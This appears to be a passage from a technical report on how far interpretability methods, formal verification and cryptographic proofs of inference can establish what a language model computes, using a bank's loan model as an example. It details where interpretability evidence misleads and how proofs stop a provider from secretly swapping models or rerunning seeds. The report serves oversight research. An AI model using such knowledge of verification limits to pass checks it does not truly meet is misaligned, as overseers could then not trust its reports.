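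The experiments show this can happen in practice, even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues tried the task with two pairs of shapes on a small, untrained network with random weights. With their most flexible mappings, more than 80% of interventions gave the result expected from the path.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on completing a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed procedure records the order of the names and uses it to choose the recipient. Flexible mappings reached a perfect score on untrained models of every size. These mappings also aligned the procedure with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A perfect interchange score is therefore no evidence of a reasoning path unless the researcher also limits what the mapping can do.

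The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but a search may not find it. For a procedure that stores the first shape and works out the rest later, the score stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping tested, perhaps because the mappings were still too small.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear mappings, such as rotations, may miss a ratio that the model stores in some other form, but if she allows more complex mappings, she has no principled way to decide how complex they can be.

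### Does a rock run every program?

Geiger and colleagues trace this argument to the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, with an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. Putnam and Searle criticised the simple theory that an object runs a program if someone can pair the object's states with the program's. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If someone labels these states with the successive states of a word processor, the theory implies that the rock is running a word processor.

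David Chalmers replied that the theory's conditions for running a program are too weak. In his account, each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. The rock doesn't run a word processor because its parts don't interact the way the word processor's variables do.

Causal abstraction makes similar demands, but the 2025 theorem shows that they are not enough if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. They are still inclined to accept the permissive definition of implementation, because the mapping does let someone predict and control the network. However, they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

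The shapes task illustrates the problem. Suppose a system checks whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four shapes without comparing the second pair separately. The final answer is "true" exactly when the two comparisons agree, so the first comparison and the answer together determine the second. With a suitable mapping, the system therefore counts as implementing a procedure that makes both comparisons. However, changing the first comparison while leaving the second alone requires rewriting how the system computes its answer, rather than overwriting a stored value.

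The permissive definition is too weak for a bank that wants to know whether the model computes a ratio. If the mapping computes the ratio itself, passing the test doesn't show that the model does.

### Linear mappings can mislead too

Allowing only linear mappings helps. In the Pythia experiments, their scores roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear mappings, and these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task.

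*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific weakness. A network's activations may differ between two kinds of input along one direction, while pushing them along a second, unrelated direction changes the output. A linear mapping can join the two directions, so that a swap turns a difference along the first into a push along the second. The result looks like a feature that the model uses, although the model never connects the two directions itself.

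To demonstrate this, they invented a nonsense grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows that rule. Yet in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, they found a linear mapping under which swapping the subject's gender shifted the model towards the plural verb, even on sentences they hadn't used to find the mapping.

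Their other example, the 1 carried in schoolbook addition, is more worrying because the feature is plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, Sutter and colleagues found two directions that seemed to hold this carried 1, since swaps along them changed the tens digit as predicted. But the model could add almost as well without them. Removing both directions lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

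These mappings were slightly more flexible than the rotations used in ordinary distributed alignment search, and the rotations did worse on both tasks. Rotations are therefore safer, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can mislead in the same way under stricter conditions.

A related illusion involves *dormant* directions, which hardly vary on ordinary inputs but change the output if a patch activates them. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argued that explanations based on such patches are unfaithful, because the patch also relies on a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions, so relying on them isn't wrong in itself. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also stressed that the explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model.

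That defence works for someone who wants to steer the model, but the bank needs to explain why the model refused a particular applicant. A patch that acts through a normally dormant direction shows only how someone could make the model refuse her. A researcher can check whether the direction is normally dormant by measuring whether it varies across ordinary loan files and whether removing it makes decisions worse.

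### Backups and parallel copies

Removing a component is an imperfect check of whether a model uses it. If a researcher disables the place that holds the ratio and the decisions don't change, the model may never have used that place, or other components may have taken over its role, a response known as the *Hydra effect*. Sutter and colleagues accept that the second possibility weakens their evidence about the carried 1.

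*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes such backups from parallel pathways that all contribute to the answer in an ordinary run. In the loan model, a parallel copy of the ratio would already affect the decision before the researcher intervened, whereas a backup would start to affect it, or affect it much more, after she disabled the main route. She can look for either by disabling one route while recording the rest of the network, then disabling the suspected substitute as well.

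Her conclusion may depend on whether she disables a component by setting its activations to zero or by replacing them with values from another file. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the results of these two methods disagreed completely for the same neurons. The paper also found alternative circuits more often when a model's confidence in its answer was low. If the same holds for loans, a single path may describe the model least accurately for borderline applicants, where the bank most needs an accurate description.

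*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) estimates that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and notes that redundant pathways make it hard to prove that any one circuit is both necessary and sufficient. A backup pathway that does the same division is harmless. But if the backup uses the postcode instead, the model follows the defined path only while the main pathway works, and an unusual file could be enough to disrupt that pathway.

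### New inputs, simplicity and named rivals

Geiger and colleagues emphasise testing on new inputs as the remedy. A mapping that reflects how the network works should carry over to new cases, while a contrived one probably won't. In the Pythia experiments, a flexible mapping failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared during the search.

The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples, though, because the flexible mappings and the parasite features both generalised well to unseen examples similar to those they were trained on. For the loan model, a researcher could fit the mapping with a limit of 0.40 and test it with limits of 0.30 and 0.50. If the mapping still works, she has much better evidence that the place holds the ratio, but she still can't rule out an explanation that makes the same predictions for every limit.

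Simplicity is a weaker guide. Méloux and colleagues question dismissing an entirely different explanation merely because it has one more component, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two equally minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any model fits a trivial procedure with a single variable that turns the input into the output. A strict preference for simplicity would select this procedure, from which the bank would learn nothing about ratios.

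The most dependable remedy is to name a rival and find a swap on which it makes a different prediction. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions this takes. Let D* be the average information that one intervention gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, when the researcher chooses her interventions as well as possible. If she accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, she needs on average at least

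log(1/α) / D*

interventions. When D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

With the limit fixed at 0.40, D* is zero for the claim that the place holds the ratio rather than the verdict, so no number of swaps can settle the question. Suppose she varies the limit, and the model approves the receiving applicant in 95% of swaps if the place holds the ratio but in only 5% if it holds the verdict. D* is then about 2.65. For an error rate of 5%, she needs at least 3.0 / 2.65, or just over one swap on average, so a few swaps with a new limit can be enough.

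He and colleagues applied their method to claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. But a test against the verdict rules out only the verdict and any rival that makes the same predictions, so someone still has to think of the other rivals.

### What "followed the path" can mean

A realist expects the evidence to identify the one procedure a network runs, while a pragmatist only needs an explanation to be useful and can accept several. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results.

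The bank doesn't need to settle that dispute, because many of the descriptions that survive its tests are compatible. A model that stores the ratio as a percentage, or keeps two copies of it, still computes the ratio and compares it with the limit, and the path doesn't specify the ratio's format or location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and a procedure under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where in the network each quantity is. An engineer who wants to monitor the ratio on live files needs to know its location, but the bank doesn't if it only wants to know whether the model uses the ratio.

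"The model followed path P" can reasonably mean that the model's quantities affect one another as P specifies, on a stated set of inputs and under a stated kind of mapping, and that testing has ruled out the rival descriptions that would change the bank's conclusions. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every description not ruled out gives the same answer to every question the bank will ask.

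The difference between procedures may matter for the applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments. A network might carry out both checks side by side and refuse her if she fails either one. Swapping ratios and counts of missed payments can't distinguish that network from one that checks the ratio first, because both make the same decision for every combination of values.

Swaps are more informative if the model also has to name its reason. Under the bank's rule, replacing her four missed payments with none should leave the ratio as the reason, while replacing her ratio with 0.30 should change the reason to missed payments. These results would show which check takes precedence in the model's stated reason, but not which one the network runs first. If the bank needs the model to ignore missed payments until the ratio has passed, it has to write that into the path, so that a researcher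 can test whether the model had already used the missed payments when it refused her.

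## What can be proved mathematically about a network's internals?

Researchers can prove that a small network answers correctly at least a certain share of the time, and that one part of a small network is enough to reproduce the whole network's output over a range of inputs. Nobody appears to have proved that a large language model, as its developer trained it, follows a particular reasoning path.

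*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. An interchange score comes from a sample of swaps, so even a model that scores 100% could fail on a swap outside the sample.

Such proofs are possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed calculation, but running every input quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer and vocabularies get larger. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 give 64⁴ inputs, or 16.8 million, which a computer can easily run. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10^5,000. The bank's engineer could run all 5.2 billion loan files only because she had fixed the wording. A proof about ordinary prompts has to cover enormous groups of inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network works.

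### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each had a single layer with one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the input) and no blocks of neurons.

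The researchers first worked out how these networks find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. Given 12, 40, 7 and 25, the network puts roughly 100 million times as much weight on 40 as on 25, so it answers 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 1 input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

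They then proved theorems of the form

E[f(correct answer, M(t))] ≥ b

where M(t) is the network's answer to the input t, f is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over all inputs. In words, the network's accuracy is at least b. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the true accuracy. A computer then performs the calculation on one network's weights, and the result is b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

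| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How attention combines the four numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that larger numbers attract more attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The cubic proof is so named because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It keeps the largest number and the last one (the network gives its answer at the last position) and replaces the others with copies of a single number. For 12, 40, 7 and 25, it checks inputs that contain 40, 25 and otherwise only 12s, and inputs that contain 40, 25 and otherwise only 7s. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the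 two would alone. If the network is right on the simplified inputs, it must also be right on the original.

The sub-cubic proof saves more computation by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and assuming that the network always gets the worst number in that group. It guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, although the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

### Why small errors add up

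A short proof describes part of the network in simplified form. It doesn't calculate what the description leaves out, so it has to assume the worst case. In the four-number networks, one pattern in the attention scores, "larger number, more attention", is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, which leaves very little unexplained. But the scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, they had to allow for the worst combination of the errors. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the theorem guaranteed almost nothing.

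Suppose the loan model has 36 layers, and each adds an unexplained error of +1 or −1 to a score that decides between "approve" and "refuse". If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 6. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 36. If the score is 10 away from flipping the decision, the errors probably won't change it, but the proof fails because they could. The problem is worse if later layers can magnify earlier errors, because the worst-case error can then multiply from layer to layer.

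Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, better understanding won't always lead to a shorter proof.

### The theorem is about accuracy

The brute-force proof gives the strongest guarantee even though it treats the network as a black box. This is possible because all three theorems concern only how often the network is right, which is a version of the output claim. The mechanism helps to shorten the proof but isn't part of what the theorems state. Gross and colleagues' claim to "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm" goes further than their theorems do.

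A short proof with a strong guarantee is still evidence about the mechanism, because a proof based on a false description of the network would usually need large allowances for error. Gross and colleagues found that their guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the "larger number, more attention" pattern more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many qualities of a good explanation. If a researcher used the ratio to construct a short proof that the loan model agrees with the rule on 99.9% of files, she would have proved a statement about the model's decisions and gained some evidence that it uses the ratio.

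*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) comes closer to a theorem about the mechanism. It studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had found an algorithm that matched such a network, but they hadn't explained how its neurons carried out their part of the algorithm. The paper explains the neurons as performing a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many thin slices, and supports this explanation with a formal proof. The result describes how the networks compute their answers, but it covers only small networks and one arithmetic task.

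### Certified circuits

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and an unwanted result, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces that result. If it fails, it may find an input that does, or it may give up. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits with guarantees. A researcher who tests a circuit in the usual way compares it with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead check it on every input in a continuous region, such as all versions of an image in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount:

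1. Make a copy of the circuit and hold everything outside it at fixed values.
2. Feed the same input to the copy and the full network, so that the pair acts as one larger network with two sets of outputs.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

One method starts with the whole network as the circuit and removes one component at a time, but only if a verifier can still prove that the circuit's outputs match the full network's.

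| Type of image | Sampled circuits that matched the network across the whole region | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

The certified circuits matched the network across the region in 100% of cases because the method accepts only circuits that do. The sampled circuits' failure rate is more informative. Hadad and colleagues found the sampled circuits in under a second, and they were only slightly smaller than the certified ones. For traffic signs, for example, the sampled circuits had 28.9 components on average and the certified ones had 29.6.

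A second guarantee concerns patching, where researchers usually set the components outside the circuit to zero or to an average. Hadad and colleagues had the verifier check the circuit against every value those components could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found using zeros or averages passed this stricter test in 33% to 63% of cases.

The patching guarantee would help the bank if a certified circuit for the loan model left out every component that carries the postcode. The bank would then know that nothing those components did within the region could change the output by more than δ. But as with any circuit, the guarantee doesn't show what the remaining components compute, and more than one circuit may satisfy it. The networks in these experiments were small image classifiers, mostly of designs that researchers use to benchmark verifiers.

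### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes because it is easier to understand. But a circuit can contain unnecessary components even when removing any one of them breaks it. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a and b, in which the correct output is b. One component returns b and two others each return a. The circuit combines all three with XOR, so the two copies of a cancel. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that still returns b.

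The number of checks depends heavily on how small the circuit has to be. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. If the heads are the components:

- About 8 checks are enough to find a circuit with at least one component that it can't do without.
- Removing heads one at a time takes 144 checks, and repeating this until no single head can go may take about 20,000.
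- Trying every possible circuit would take 2¹⁴⁴ checks, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

With certified circuits, each check is a slow call to the verifier. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components can never make a valid circuit invalid, one pass through the components is enough to rule out hidden redundancy, like the two copies of a. They also show when their two guarantees together meet this condition.

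Finding the smallest circuit remains much harder. The method turns it into an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case, but modern solvers often do well in practice. In some of the experiments, the ordinary one-pass search had already found a circuit of the smallest possible size.

### How far verifiers reach into language models

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that compares verifiers on speed and the size of problem they can handle. Most verifiers start with the range of each input, calculate the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. This loses precision because it ignores connections between quantities. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms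 as unrelated allows anything from −1 to 1. Attention is especially difficult because it multiplies quantities that depend on the same words.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that tracks more of these connections. The paper examines whether an attention head would keep giving most weight to the same token under every small change to the numbers that represent the input. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 test prompts but the other on only one prompt, so two heads with the same label can differ greatly in stability.

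The method becomes weaker and slower as models grow. In the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Zhang and colleagues certified 70.2% of cases in the first layer and 47.9% in the second. In a version with 355 million weights, they certified 41.1% in the second layer, even though they allowed smaller changes. Each prompt took about 45 minutes on this larger model. A direct search for violations suggests that the true figure for the larger model could be as high as 90.9%, so the method probably missed many stable cases.

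Zhang and colleagues describe all these results as sound, but those beyond the first layer rely on an error estimate from samples, doubled for safety. The researchers looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the estimate is large enough.

The regions are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, changes of the size they usually allowed cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. For the loan model, a region that small around an applicant's file would contain no other file, since even changing her debt payments from 1,600 to 1,601 would move the file outside it. For a much smaller model, Zhang and colleagues also covered regions that contained five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a bank would need.

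### What a theorem about a path would have to say

A theorem about the loan rule would first have to specify a set of files, D, and a place in the network for each quantity. Let h(x) be the activations at the ratio's place when the model reads file x, and let ρ be a fixed rule that reads a number from those activations. The theorem would then have to state that, for every pair of files x and y in D:

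- ρ(h(x)) is within δ of x's debt divided by x's income.
- If h(y) replaces h(x), the model makes the decision that the rule gives for y's ratio and x's missed payments.
- The place for missed payments passes the same two tests.
- If both places keep their values and everything else in the same layers takes its values from any other file, the decision doesn't change.

The last condition rules out a postcode effect that bypasses both places. If the bank also wants the model to check the ratio before the missed payments, the theorem needs another condition about the order.

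These are the interchange and scrubbing tests again, but they must now hold for every case rather than a percentage of cases, which makes them far harder to check, even on the small set of files with fixed wording. Those 5.2 billion files form about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and testing them all would take around 860,000 years at a million runs a second. The tolerance δ would also have to be below about 0.000005, because an applicant with debt payments of 7,999 and an income of 19,997 is over the limit by only 0.00001. A bank might reasonably exclude files this close to the limit, but it would have to say so in the theorem.

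The person who writes the theorem also has to specify what "ratio" and "income" mean. This is easy on a standard form, where income is the number on a certain line. If an applicant writes that she earns "48,000 before tax, plus commission", the writer has to decide what counts as income. It is harder to specify what the terms mean in the activations. A researcher would probably find h and ρ through a search and then write them into the theorem as definitions. If ρ reads the wrong quantity, the first condition will be false and the proof will fail. But, as with interchange tests, if ρ can do the division itself, a model could pass without ever forming a ratio. People therefore have to judge whether ρ is simple enough for the proof to show that the model formed the ratio, even though a computer can check that the proof is valid.

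In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give reasons for caution about using the ready-made labels of a sparse autoencoder, one of whose features might correspond to "income". They replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In GPT-2's worst layer, only 27% of the features that appeared on either list appeared on both. In one example, a slight rewording of a sentence about culturing a pathogen activated features for workplace culture. The model itself isn't perfectly stable either, since the same kind of change altered GPT-2's next word in 21% of cases.

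Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to prove an upper limit on how far the autoencoder's copy of the activations could differ from the originals at any point in a region. The gap grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder to lower this limit cut it by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers have no general logic for moving from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms.

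### The nearest thing to a path theorem

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to proving a theorem of this kind for a language model. The model's task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The network has about 8,000 weights and is made of components that are easy to verify. Somani proved that a trained circuit in it followed a simple reference program, which finds the opening mark and copies its type, on all 128 inputs.

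This didn't work on a network the size of GPT-2. Somani searched one for circuits that close quotations and circuits that close brackets. The bracket circuits were perfect on the prompts used to find them, but got 247 of 256 new prompts right in one round and 255 of 256 in the next. In the third round, a bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads. The quotation circuit in that round missed one prompt in 512.

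Somani then changed the network. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which token to read, and adjusted only the weights that belonged to those programs. The final circuit needed just one of the two. It passes information from the input through one block of neurons to the program, and from there to the answer. In 67 seconds, he proved for a list of 1,280 prompts that:

- the circuit always chooses the same mark as the reference program;
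- changes to irrelevant content never affect the choice;
- each of the three connections is necessary for some prompts;
- small disturbances just before the answer don't alter it.

This is close to a reasoning path, because the theorem specifies the parts, their order and how they depend on one another. But running the 1,280 prompts would be enough to confirm the choices themselves, and the circuit fails on an input outside that list, which Somani preserved. When he removed both programs, the full network still chose the right mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts by another route. The theorem therefore describes a circuit that the network doesn't need for most of its answers. Somani limits the claim to the modified network and concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

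His proof applies to exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results. He measured the difference and found it tiny, but this doesn't prove that it always is. A theorem about a set of weights also can't show that those weights were used to decide a particular application, which requires a different kind of proof.

### Heuristic arguments

A *heuristic argument* provides a useful estimate instead of a guarantee. Researchers calculate the estimate from the weights, assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed the idea in 2022, and Gross and colleagues suggest it as a possible way around their problem with compounding errors. For the 36 layers with errors of +1 or −1, the estimated total error would be about 6, whereas a guarantee would have to allow for 36.

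*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, shows how to estimate a wide MLP's average output from its weights, substantially more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. An MLP is a simple network made only of layers of neurons, without attention. If the method could be extended to large trained models, it might help with rare failures because, unlike random testing, it wouldn't need to encounter an error to detect one.

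However, the networks in that experiment had random weights, which make independence a natural assumption. Training makes parts of a network depend on each other. If all 36 errors in the loan model came from the applicant's postcode, they would push in the same direction and add up to 36. The estimate of 6 would be far too low until somebody noticed the common cause. A bank could use a heuristic argument to decide where to look for problems, but couldn't rely on it to rule them out.

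### Can guarantees scale?

Hadad and colleagues are optimistic because verifiers are improving quickly and their method can use each new verifier. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify a language model block by block. They would prove that each block's outputs stay within the input range already covered for the next block, which avoids analysing the whole model at once. This doesn't yet work even for GPT-2, where the range they could handle at one layer was about five times too small. To fix this, they suggest using more computing time, allowing wider ranges for some blocks and retraining the model to be easier to verify. They have applied their single-layer checks to a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and they consider extending them to other models mainly an engineering task.

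The results so far give reasons to doubt that these proofs will scale to large networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that compact proofs and certified circuits both still work only on small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between what they could certify and what was probably true grew with the width of the network. Gross and colleagues pointed out that there may be no short account of why a large network's small errors cancel, and faster computers wouldn't remove that difficulty. If a behaviour is spread across the whole network, as with Somani's brackets, there is also no small circuit on which to base a short proof.

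For today's large models, the sceptics have the stronger case. Even results about a single layer are slow to obtain and incomplete in models far smaller than commercial ones. The optimists' best evidence comes from networks retrained or rebuilt to make a proof easier. A bank that wants a theorem about its loan model would probably need a developer willing to retrain or rebuild the model for that purpose.

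## What does a cryptographic proof of inference establish?

A cryptographic proof of inference establishes that a particular set of weights, run on a particular input, gives a particular output. It doesn't show what the computation means, so a provider can prove that a lending model ran correctly even if the model bases its decisions on postcode.

The bank needs such a proof because it rents its model. It sends a file over the internet and gets back "refuse". The provider may have used a cheaper model that day, or an intruder may have altered the reply, and the bank can't tell from the word alone. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement that the provider has to prove as

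y = F(W, x, r)

Here W is the weights, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice of token. F is the complete procedure that turns these into the reply, y. In Sable, the seed depends on a number that the customer picks, so the provider can't rerun a file with new seeds until it gets the decision it wants. The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces that decision, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

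### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value that fixes the model's weights so that nobody can swap them unnoticed. The provider computes this value with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches the published one.

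The bank could repeat the run only if it had the weights and the hardware. A proof lets it check the run with much less work. Most of a language model's arithmetic is adding up long lists of products, and Sable checks these sums with a method called *sumcheck*. Suppose the provider has committed to four numbers, with 3 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 7 in the bottom row, and claims that they add up to 17.

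1. The provider sends a formula for the total of a row, 8 + X, where X is 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom row. The bank checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The bank picks a random value for X, say 10. The formula gives 18.
3. The provider now has to show that the two columns, continued in straight lines to an imaginary row 10, add up to 18. The left column falls by 1 per row and reaches −7, while the right column rises by 2 per row and reaches 25.
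4. Only two numbers remain. The bank and the provider repeat the steps until there is one, which the bank checks against the commitment.

If the provider had claimed a total of 20, it would have needed a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. That formula describes a different straight line from the true one, and two different lines meet at most once. Unless the bank picks the value of X where they meet, the provider's next claim is also false, and so is each later claim, until the last one fails the check against the commitment. In Sable, each random value in these exchanges comes from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. For steps that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the provider shows that every result appears in a fixed table.

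The bank doesn't have to take part live, because the provider derives each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far. Anyone can check the finished proof later. A dishonest provider could retry in the hope of lucky values, but Solberg puts its chance of success at about 1 in 10³¹ per attempt, taking into account a puzzle that adds computation to each attempt.

"Proof" therefore means something slightly weaker here than in mathematics. The bank has to assume that the hash function has no exploitable weakness and that the checking program is correct. For FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, the researchers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise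 that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

### Why the proof covers an integer version of the model

Language models normally run in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

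On a real chip, the order of arithmetic operations depends on the software and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A different order can slightly change the numerical result. That can change one token, and the model then continues from different text. The same weights, prompt and seed can therefore produce different replies, so there is no fixed function F for a proof to describe.

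Solberg replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding step is exactly defined. The weights, for example, become whole numbers from −127 to 127. The arithmetic inside the proof wraps round at about 2.1 billion, as a clock does at 12. Without further checks, a provider could change a number by that amount and still pass, so Sable also proves that the quantities stay within limits.

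The integer version is a different model from the original. On a standard test text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A common 8-bit compression of the same model agreed with the original at 95.5% of positions. The integer version's accuracy on whole questions fell by less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems.

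The provider has to serve the integer version to customers, since that is the model the proof describes. Solberg's software for serving it kept up with the 8-bit version on single requests and generated text at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed on 32 requests at once. The bank would also have to repeat its own tests, as after any retraining, especially for applicants near the limit.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to avoid this problem by proving ordinary floating-point inference, including random sampling. If the claim holds up, the bank could keep the model it had already tested. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is separate from Anthropic's. One of the reported proofs, for a model with 0.6 billion weights, took about 450 seconds. Part of the argument that such proofs keep the weights secret is still missing.

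### What current systems can prove

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for much smaller models. Solberg notes that an earlier system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic tested FlashProve on the same open model.

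| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
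| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What a proof checks | Every token of the reply, where it stops, and any random choices | By default, one token |

FlashProve's speed comes to about 9 seconds per request in a full batch. A customer who wants a single proof may wait longer, since *Maverick* (2026) reports 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version on the same tokens, and a FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as a standard program needs to process the same text. This may be affordable for high-value decisions. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so a lender that decides a million applications a year would pay about $64,000 and keep three GPUs busy all year. Keeping all the proofs would take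 about 140 terabytes of storage.

FlashProve can be used with secret weights because its proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning that they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement being proved. Each Sable proof discloses a few of the values behind the commitment. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer could reconstruct every weight, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open models. Neither system yet covers a leading commercial model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has announced no plans to integrate FlashProve into its Claude services.

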